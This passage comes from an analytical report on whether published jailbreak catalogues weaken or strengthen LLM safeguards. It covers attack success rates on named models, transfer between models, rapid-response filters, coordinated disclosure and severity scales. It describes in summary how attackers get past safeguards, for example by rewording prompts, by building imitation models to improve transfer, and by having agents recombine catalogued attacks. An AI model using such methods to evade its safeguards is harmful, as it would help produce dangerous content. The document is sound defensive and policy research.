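Agents with the library did far better than those without it, and they made most of their progress by recombining and tuning the methods it contained. The agents without it could have looked for other methods online, though nobody told them to, and one did find and use another method. An organised collection with code and results apparently helped agents much more than the same ideas scattered around the web.

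In another run, agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed as a filter. Their best algorithm got past it on 80% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing method. But these algorithms all need the target's gradients, so an attacker cannot run them directly on a hosted model such as Fable 5.

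### Whether techniques carry over to other models

A catalogue is most useful to attackers if its entries still work on models released later. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on 150 small models. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two models from each of those by running the same safety training twice. They sent all 150 models the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each.

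The top tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data, and 92% as often when the data was different. But the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of model pairs from different pretraining runs, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of the safety-training examples. An attacker who relies on one template will therefore often have to replace it when a new model comes out, which is easier with a catalogue of others to try.

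All of these models had one billion parameters or fewer, and the 150 had the same safety training, so the 92% is weak evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer from a weakly guarded model to a well-guarded one. Transfer between unlike models is probably harder. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and the two models represent text internally in similar ways. Attackers can increase that similarity by training a model they control to imitate the target's answers to harmless questions. When Angell and colleagues did this, jailbreaks developed on the imitation worked better on the target. A filter that looks for harmful requests would probably not block those questions.

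Whether an attack transfers between language models also depends on its form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks made of ordinary text transfer, while attacks that feed optimised numbers directly into a model's internal representations do not. Most catalogues contain text attacks.

### Models that nobody can patch

When a developer learns of a jailbreak for a hosted model, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix. With an open-weight model, it can only release a new version, and the attacks listed in a catalogue keep working on the old one. For example, the attack that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B will still work on every unmodified copy that people have kept.

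This increases the absolute risk, but it probably also directly increases the robustness advantage. If developers patch well-guarded hosted models and open-weight models stay unpatched, the difference between them grows. Publication may not matter much for open-weight models, since anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals by fine-tuning instead of using a jailbreak.

Open-weight models can still endanger well-guarded ones indirectly. With their safety training removed, they will write attacks on other models without refusing, as Panfilov and colleagues' models did. Attackers can also practise on them or use them to build an imitation of a closed model. Each new release gives attackers a more capable model, and developers cannot withdraw it.

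### Jailbreak texts in training data

Catalogues might also weaken later models by getting into their training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where jailbreak threads are easy to find. A model trained on many jailbreaks followed by compliant answers may learn to comply with them, but if refusals follow the jailbreaks instead, it may learn to resist them, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

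There is little evidence for this case. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that jailbreaks could contaminate data pipelines, but this is conjecture. The subtitle of *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), "Models Efficiently Learn Jailbreak Susceptibility", is relevant to deliberate fine-tuning but does not show what happens when a few forum threads end up in an enormous pretraining set.

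Chang and colleagues found that pretraining data affects how easily a model can be jailbroken. The choice of data explained 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded against their models, although the uncertainty is large (12% to 70%). Their data sets differed in sources, filtering and mixing, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of jailbreak texts, which may not have contributed to the variation.

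Another 32% of the variation came from differences between pretraining runs on the same data, which is a good reason to distrust anecdotes about single models. For example, the copied prompt that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have been in the model's training data and made the model more vulnerable, but it is at least as likely that DeepSeek never trained the model to resist it.

### Whether the advantage shrinks

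Suppose publication cuts the cost of jailbreaking a well-guarded model by a share *w* and the cost of jailbreaking a minimally guarded one by a share *m*. Then

new advantage = old advantage × (1 − *w*) / (1 − *m*).

The advantage shrinks only if *w* is larger than *m*. That attackers save money on the well-guarded model is not enough.

There is good reason to think *w* might be larger in the long run. Jailbreaking any model takes at least the effort of making one attempt and checking that it works. Once a minimally guarded model takes little more than that, further publications can hardly reduce the effort, while the effort needed for a well-guarded model can still fall a great deal.

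Of the two weaker models FAR.AI tested, Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of universal jailbreaks among random attacks, but only 1.7 times its rate among expert attacks. Grok's rate had reached 77% and had little room left to rise, so expert knowledge cut Gemini's advantage by about half.

Nothing similar is visible for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the expert's attacks failed too. Universal jailbreaks were at least about 20 times as common against Grok 4.5 as against either of these models when estimated from the random attacks, and at least 128 times as common when estimated from the expert's. Knowing what works may well have widened the gap.

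But both numbers are minimums, so the true gap could have narrowed unnoticed. If one random attack in a million works on Fable 5 and one expert attack in a thousand does, expertise has made success a thousand times more likely, yet a test of 1,500 attacks could easily miss it. Timm and colleagues report that the expert's choices raised the average success rate against every model, generally most where safeguards were already weakest. So even the strongest models may have been affected to some degree.

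A second catalogue gives a similar ranking. Wu, Wang and colleagues converted 30 published attacks and made 4,800 attempts on each of three models. The attempts succeeded 90.6% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the last two, but Wu, Wang and colleagues counted individual successes on general collections of harmful requests. Published attacks are much more useful against the less guarded model, but the experiment has no measurement from before publication, so it cannot show whether the gap used to be larger.

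Given these results, defending the erosion view requires a case in which published material reduced the effort of jailbreaking a well-guarded model by a larger proportion than it did for a minimally guarded one. Static combinations of known techniques haven't provided such a case for the strongest models. Adaptive attacks are more likely to provide one, because an attacker could start from a published idea and keep revising it. If catalogues are wearing down the best safeguards, they should shorten the seven hours or more that an expert needed to jailbreak the later of the two systems the UK AI Security Institute compared.

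Supporters would also have to separate the effect of publication from that of better attacker models, which would make jailbreaking easier even if nobody published anything new. And they would have to show that catalogues still save attackers effort after developers, who can read the same catalogues, have responded.

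## The case that publishing attacks strengthens defences

Supporters of publication think it helps defenders more than attackers, because developers can read the same catalogues and a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. An attacker gets another technique to try, which may not work, while a developer gets a working example of a flaw, which it can use to train its filters, test later models and compare its safeguards with a competitor's. Publication also makes a known flaw harder to ignore.

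If they are right, publishing an attack should make models harder to jailbreak when their developers respond to it, but do little to protect other models. Catalogues would then widen the existing gap in robustness between well-guarded models and the rest.

### What defenders do with a published attack

The most obvious use for published attacks is adversarial training, which needs a supply of successful attacks. A company's own red-teamers can only think of so many. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected came from about 800 accounts, probably more people than any developer had attacking its models at the time. OpenAI seems to have used jailbreaks like these in 2023, when human-written ones abruptly stopped working on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

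Published attacks also make good regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back. Each new model comes from a new training run, so it may not resist every attack its predecessor did. A developer can keep every known jailbreak, run them all on each new model, and delay the release if any of them work. Much of the software for this is free. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes scoring modules from 0DIN that rate an answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. The modules plug into two testing tools, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Testers can therefore see whether an old attack extracts less prohibited content than it did before, as well as whether the model refused.

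Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak written for its predecessor. DeepSeek could have tested the model against that jailbreak before release, and the model would have failed.

A shared set of attacks also lets outsiders compare developers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark that measures a model's "resilience gap", the difference between its safety in ordinary use and its safety under attack. Of 39 text models, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Public techniques also made it easier for FAR.AI to build its leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that other developers already run in production, so a company that falls short can hardly argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

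Developers can train their models on a public set of attacks, which makes it a weaker test. Xu and colleagues showed that such training alone could account for much of the gap between older and newer models. A high score is therefore better evidence that a developer has patched known flaws than that its model will resist unknown attacks.

Publication may matter most where a developer would otherwise do nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the only response was automated. When FAR.AI tested the company's Grok 4.5 nine months later, chemistry was the cheapest domain to break. Grok 4.5 was a newer model and may have had different flaws, but private reporting had evidently not led to strong safeguards for chemistry.

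Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying, because a record that they knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. A public demonstration makes it much harder for them to claim ignorance. DeepSeek's August 2026 model was substantially safer than the April version that FAR.AI had publicly criticised in May. Supporters of public pressure would expect this improvement, although DeepSeek may already have been planning it.

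### Rapid response

Blocking a single published prompt does little if attackers can reword it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to block the whole class. They started from the observation that no defence had yet stopped every jailbreak, and asked how well a developer could do if it responded quickly to the ones it saw. The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects one or a few examples of a new jailbreak from a public post, a private report or its own traffic.
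2. A language model writes many variants, keeping the disguise but changing the harmful request and the wording. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation.
3. The developer retrains an input filter to block the variants, using ordinary requests as well so that it does not learn to block those too.
4. The new filter goes in front of the model, which itself stays the same.

Retraining a filter takes far less computation than retraining a large model, so the developer can repeat the process whenever a new attack appears.

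Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants, and fine-tuning an input filter worked best. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on jailbreaks like the examples and more than 15-fold on a set that differed from them. An attack that worked on 48% of requests would work on at most 0.2% after the first reduction, or 3.2% after the second.

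The 15-fold figure is more relevant to mechanism reuse, in which the prompts are new to the filter. At a 3.2% success rate, an attacker would need about 31 attempts on average instead of two, if the attempts were independent. A program could make that many in minutes, so the filter alone would not stop a determined attacker. But about 30 of the attempts would fail, and a developer that monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

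Peng and colleagues also found that how well the defence worked depended heavily on the number of variants and the quality of the model writing them. This suggests that better language models help developers as well as attackers, because developers can use them to write better training examples for their filters.

Those experiments used models that are now old. More recently, Anthropic trained a classifier against the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. The classifier was ready within 18 days of the US government's order restricting the model. Anthropic reports that it blocks over 99% of attempts using the technique in Amazon's report, a result more comparable to Peng and colleagues' 240-fold result than to their 15-fold one. Other researchers have tried retraining a jailbreak detector every week instead of waiting for an emergency.

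Developers disagree about how practical it is to fix jailbreaks quickly. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this, pointing out that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports them, but only for one technique in one domain, and that jailbreak got more attention than most because it had taken the company's best model off the market.

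Rapid response is also a weaker argument for publication than it may seem, because only the developer needs to see the attack. A private report would provide the same examples without giving them to attackers. Publication helps mainly when the developer has no working channel for private reports, or when other developers need the examples too.

Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. A developer that responds quickly to every published attack may still face new ones, although they should take more skill to find.

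### The older dispute over software flaws

Security researchers were debating whether to publish software flaws decades before chatbot jailbreaks existed. Three studies examined the assumptions behind that debate, and their findings do not all support the same side.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, asked whether finding flaws makes software safer. Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If a program has thousands of flaws, two people searching separately will rarely find the same one, so a researcher will usually fix something that no attacker was about to use. Announcing the flaw also tells attackers how to break into every computer whose owner has not installed the fix. Finding flaws could still be worthwhile if it gradually reduced the number left. But Rescorla examined vulnerability records for several operating systems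 and could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate over long periods.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found better evidence that the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks. They studied 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but only slowly, and the flaws' median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other software might improve more slowly or not at all.

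*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to look for malicious files that exploited a software flaw before its public disclosure. It found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks exploiting a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times.

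Supporters of disclosure can point to the ten months in which attackers exploited flaws that defenders did not know about, while opponents can point to the enormous rise in attacks after disclosure. The number of attacks is an imperfect measure of harm, because a few attacks on carefully chosen targets may do more damage than many attempts against computers that are mostly patched.

### Where the comparison with jailbreaks fails

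A software patch usually removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, but blocking a jailbreak prompt does not remove the weakness that made it work. If a model can understand an encoding that its safety training never covered, it can still read other prompts in that encoding after one is blocked. Rapid response reduces this problem by training on variants, but does not eliminate it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model stays in use for *T* days, and there is a probability *p* that attackers already know a particular jailbreak. If only they know it, it causes *h* units of harm a day. If everyone knows it, it causes *H*. A fix takes *d* days, and afterwards a share *r* of the harm continues because variants still work. The expected harm is then

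- *phT* if nobody reports or publishes the jailbreak;
- *H*[*d* + *r*(*T* − *d*)] if someone publishes it and the developer fixes it;
- *ph*[*d* + *r*(*T* − *d*)] if someone reports it privately and the developer fixes it.

The following hypothetical figures use *T* = 300 days, *p* = 0.3, *h* = 1, *H* = 20 and *d* = 2 days:

| What happens to the jailbreak | Expected harm after a perfect fix (*r* = 0) | Expected harm if 5% gets through (*r* = 0.05) |
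|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports or publishes it | 90 | 90 |
| Published and fixed | 40 | 338 |
| Reported privately and fixed | 0.6 | 5 |

With a perfect fix, publication causes less than half as much harm as silence, but if 5% of the later harm continues, it causes nearly four times as much. The two are equal when *r*, the share that continues, is about 0.8%, so in this example publication is better only if the fix prevents more than 99% of the later harm. Software patches often prevent that much where people install them, but jailbreak filters may not, at least against new variants.

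Private reporting does best in both columns, but only because the developer acts on the report. If the developer ignores it, the expected harm goes back to 90. If someone publishes the jailbreak and the developer still does nothing, the expected harm rises to 6,000. Supporters of publication count on public pressure to make this outcome rare, but DeepSeek's unpatched jailbreak shows it can still happen.

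The supply of flaws also differs between software and language models. Ozment and Schechter could observe old flaws running out because 61% of the code in the last version they studied predated the first and had not changed. Developers replace leading language models within months, and Chang and colleagues found that the most effective attack often differed even between small models pretrained on the same data. Each new model may therefore have some new weaknesses. But a developer can keep adding to its collection of attacks, and can carry that collection and the filters trained on it from one model to the next.

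The software studies are a poor guide to hosted or open-weight models. The rise in attacks after disclosure depends on people who have not yet installed the patch. Hosted models have an important advantage over ordinary software because they have no such users, while existing copies of an open-weight model never get the patch.

Fixing a jailbreak can also make a model less useful to legitimate users, whereas a well-made software patch normally leaves a program's useful functions alone. Fable 5's new classifier stopped a suspected misuse partly by treating a larger share of ordinary programming as suspicious. A developer that responded to every published jailbreak this way could end up with a secure model that people found too irritating to use.

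### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies and researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to keep it secret for a limited time, typically a few months. The company fixes the flaw in that time and the researcher can then publish, so no single company can keep it secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has run a version of this since 1988. It takes reports, arranges fixes with all the companies affected and publishes advisories once the fixes are out.

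In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that AI companies had adopted a much worse arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement can take part. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. The agreements also do not clearly permit participants to warn another company whose model has the same flaw, which is a serious gap because universal jailbreaks can work on several companies' models.

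Other companies do less to collect reports of jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google refers people to its products' feedback buttons, which don't let them describe the jailbreak method. Testers also risk breaking a company's usage policy just by trying to get harmful answers.

Anthropic runs a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to political pressure after the model's suspension, rather than to a difference in how dangerous the subjects are.

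They want developers to make several changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The agreements should also let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. Developers should accept reports all year, publish their criteria for judging severity, and regularly share jailbreak data with each other. If a developer grades reports itself, researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert.

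Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term measure. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the jailbreak, after which researchers would receive a bounty and could publish with credit. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. These figures would help settle whether publication strengthens defences, because outsiders now rarely know when a developer learned of a jailbreak or when it stopped working.

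Parts of this system exist. The reporting tool FLARE-AI, which researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, can send a report into CERT/CC's coordination process, but it still depends on developers choosing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says in *FMF Information-Sharing* that its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement. An exchange limited to members could also increase the robustness advantage, since it would warn developers that already invest in safeguards and leave out non-members.

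The compromise has weaknesses. No waiting period protects existing copies of an open-weight model. General descriptions are riskier now that agents can rebuild attacks from a paper's text, although a paper contains far more detail than the short summaries Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind. Researchers may also lose patience with a developer that keeps asking for more time, which is why the proposal sets a limit.

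If nothing changes, researchers will keep publishing jailbreaks on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a warning from Anthropic that people who have no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on the black market. Coordinated disclosure should be compared with those outcomes, not with a world in which researchers report every jailbreak privately to the developer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

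The export controls on Fable 5 showed what can happen when a company and a government have no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

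The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Anthropic complied with the decision but disagreed with it. Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak.

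Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed routine defensive work that its filters blocked only as a precaution. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

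By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was real but gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it worked with the government and Amazon on the review. It also says that CAISI researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines scores on four axes:

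| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of offensive task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a real attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score determines a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the developer can't fix the problem quickly.

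Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0, and jailbreaks of the best models generally become less serious as weaker models catch up.

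A technique gets the full score on the discoverability axis if it is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak, including in a catalogue, can therefore raise its severity without changing what it does. This makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, because more people can use a public technique.

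It also gives researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks rather than report them confidentially. Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and one reported confidentially may get a lower score, and a slower fix, than one posted online. The draft also does not make clear how to score an easy technique that a trusted reporter has kept quiet, because such a technique meets one condition for a full score and another for 0.

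Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. CVSS avoids part of this problem because its base score describes the flaw itself, while a separate optional measure records whether working attack code is in circulation. A jailbreak scale could do the same, so that readers could see whether a high score reflected a technique's power or its popularity.

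The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar to CVSS and says it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the draft's four axes. Competing developers may find a scale from an industry body easier to adopt than one from Anthropic. But developers can still have a reason to understate the severity of flaws in their own models, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so an independent grader would have to apply the scale.

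Pliny the Liberator, well known for posting jailbreaks publicly, said in July 2026 that a universal jailbreak was being withheld. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from people who would only have copied it, but it does not stop others from finding the same technique. It also leaves the developer without examples for training a filter, unless someone shares them privately.

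## What has happened to published jailbreaks over time

If catalogues weaken safeguards, published jailbreaks should keep working, or lead to new ones faster than developers can block them. If publication mainly helps defenders, a jailbreak should stop working soon after it becomes public, at least on models whose developers respond. Several teams have run the same attacks on one model for months, or on its successive versions. Exact prompts usually stopped working once the developer updated the model, but the ideas behind them often worked for longer, and old prompts still worked on some new models.

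### Forum prompts in 2023

Shen and colleagues report that one of the most effective prompts in their collection had "persisted online for over 240 days". They measured persistence as the number of days between the first and last times someone posted a prompt from the same family of similar prompts. The figure does not show that the prompt worked for 240 days, because the success rates come from separate tests on fixed versions of the models. An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as over 100 days, so it probably grew because they went on collecting posts.

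Most prompts disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues sorted their collection into 131 families, and about nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average, and only about two accounts shared each one. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and spread to about seven sites each. People may have copied the prompts that worked.

To find out how long the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them, five from each large family, on three versions of GPT-3.5:

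| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success of plain requests | Average success of the 55 prompts | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but had lost most of their effectiveness by November. The model had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. It had not become better at recognising harm in general, because forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak worked as often as before. When Shen and colleagues put a harmless sum, 1 + 1, into prompts that had stopped working, the November version refused to answer it.

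This kind of protection was easy to get around. Small random changes to 5% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the best success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and changes to 10% raised it to 85.7%. Across all the prompts, different ways of rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

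### Seven months of repeated tests

Chu and colleagues ran 12 published attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 Turbo users from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. All but one of the attacks then became less effective. The prompts copied from forums and most of the obfuscation attacks largely stopped working, while three automated attacks that generate new prompts stayed fairly stable.

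OpenAI did not switch GPT-4 users to a new version during those months. Only two of the attacks became less effective against it, and only slightly, even though some had been public for about a year. Jailbreaks evidently stop working when a developer changes the model or its filters, not simply because time passes.

Chu and colleagues also took the three prompts with the most votes on the website JailbreakChat and tried them on nine models. These are the results for four of them:

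| Model | Plain requests | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 100% | 56% | 52% |

The published prompts worked less often on Llama 3.1 than asking directly did. Chu and colleagues think the model had learned to reject these prompts whatever question they contained. All three prompts worked at least half the time on DeepSeek-V3, even though it was the newest model tested and came out more than a year after they became public. A prompt written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor later worked on V4-Pro too.

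Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta, reduced the average success rate of all three prompts to zero across the nine models. It was almost as effective against automated attacks that vary forum prompts. But against an attack in which a language model writes new prompts and refines them, it reduced the success rate only from 65% to 59%. How well a filter works against mechanism reuse seems to depend on how much of the original wording the attacker keeps.

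### Successive versions under rebuilt attacks

A fairer test of whether published ideas expire is to build the attack again for each new model. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, did this with three automated attacks from 2023, using successive versions of OpenAI's, Meta's and Alibaba's models. Resistance went up and down:

- Among the versions of GPT-3.5, the one from November 2023 resisted best, and its successor from January 2024 was weaker.
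- GPT-4's January 2024 version held up best against all three attacks, but the April version was the weakest of all against one of them.
- GPT-4o's November 2024 version was generally better than the two before it.
- Llama 3 8B Instruct did better than Llama 2 7B Chat against two of the attacks and worse against the third.

The November version of GPT-3.5 was also unusually bad at ordinary tasks. On one test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, it scored 18.9%, against 87.4% for the version before and 74.2% for the one after. It often failed because it ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures had damaged its other abilities. Its trouble following instructions could also have made it resist jailbreaks, since a model that follows instructions badly may follow a jailbreak's instructions badly too. But that would not explain why it refused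 to add 1 and 1, so OpenAI had probably trained it against jailbreaks as well.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports a steadier improvement. It compares 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and attack success generally falls as the models get newer, most clearly within a single family. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is concrete and complete, so a model that agrees to help but produces nothing useful does not count as jailbroken. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues often compared versions released a few months apart, and a general improvement over several years can include many small reversals.

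### Keeping a filter up to date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to retrain a jailbreak detector regularly, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and did not retrain it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, because people had switched to prompts that looked different.

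They then retrained the detector every week, adding the new week's requests to its training data and treating the detector's own labels for them as correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% on harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Human labels for every request did no better, and collecting them would have been much more expensive.

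This kind of self-training works only if each week's jailbreaks closely resemble earlier ones. Most did, which suggests that people were mainly copying and adjusting known prompts. The method failed against unfamiliar attacks. Two automated attacks that were missing from the data often got harmful answers, but the detector caught only 10% and 14% of their successful prompts.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor removes the harmful question from the user's prompt, inserts ten others in turn, and checks whether the model answers those too. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful prompts from one of the two unfamiliar attacks and 79% from the other, but on ordinary forum prompts it was less accurate than the detector.

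These results are for filters and do not show whether the model behind them became harder to jailbreak. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and were not trying to evade it. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that sampled ten prompts a day from 76 found in archived copies of JailbreakChat, favouring those with many votes or gaining votes quickly. The gradual change that made weekly retraining so successful may therefore partly reflect how people voted, and real attackers may switch techniques more abruptly.

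### Why old test sets now make models look safe

By 2026, some well-known attacks had stopped working on leading models. Chu and colleagues tested an automated attack from 2023 that uses one language model to write and refine prompts for another, and it succeeded on 71% of requests to GPT-4. When Fang and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.1, it never succeeded. The two teams used different questions and judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. This attack writes new prompts for every target, so its failure shows that published methods, as well as published prompts, can stop working.

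Other published attacks still worked on GPT-5.1, and three of them succeeded on 94%, 90% and 78% of requests. Fang and colleagues also grouped attacks by how they search for a working prompt. The success rate of attacks that revise the prompt after each of the target's replies fell from 71.5% on GPT-4 to 26.8% on GPT-5.1, while the rate for attacks that generate several independent versions of a prompt rose from 45.0% to 50.9%. Testing only one of these groups would therefore have given a misleading measure of OpenAI's progress.

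Research groups have seldom published results for stored jailbreak prompts on the newest models. A commercial study, Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent, replayed two sets of attacks stored in JailbreakBench. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 blocked all of them, and Nemotron 3 Ultra blocked all or nearly all. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with 11% of one set.

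Superagent then had an AI agent invent new attacks, drawing on a library of recent research and changing its approach after each failure. It made 12 attempts to jailbreak each model:

| Model | Score on stored attacks (100 = all blocked) | Successful new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 1 of 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.5 | 2 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.5 | 9 of 12 |

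Kimi and Claude both had perfect scores on the stored attacks, but five of the new ones worked on Kimi. Some of the difference between the two columns comes from the scoring, because Superagent counted harmful material in the model's visible reasoning only in the second test. Twelve attempts are also too few for precise rates. Even so, a perfect score on old attacks was a poor predictor of how well a model would resist new ones.

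Stored attacks make new models look safer than they are, for two reasons. Developers can train on them, as they can on any public test. Each attack was also selected because it worked on some older model, so the set's success rate on a new model has much more room to fall than to rise, even if nobody has patched anything. When Chang and colleagues compared twelve of their small models, only 4.7% of 3,212 exact prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve.

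Natural variation probably explains only a small part of the fall from 67% to 10% in five months on GPT-3.5, though, because the strongest prompts in the same experiments transferred well between models. The fall looks much more like the result of a deliberate response.

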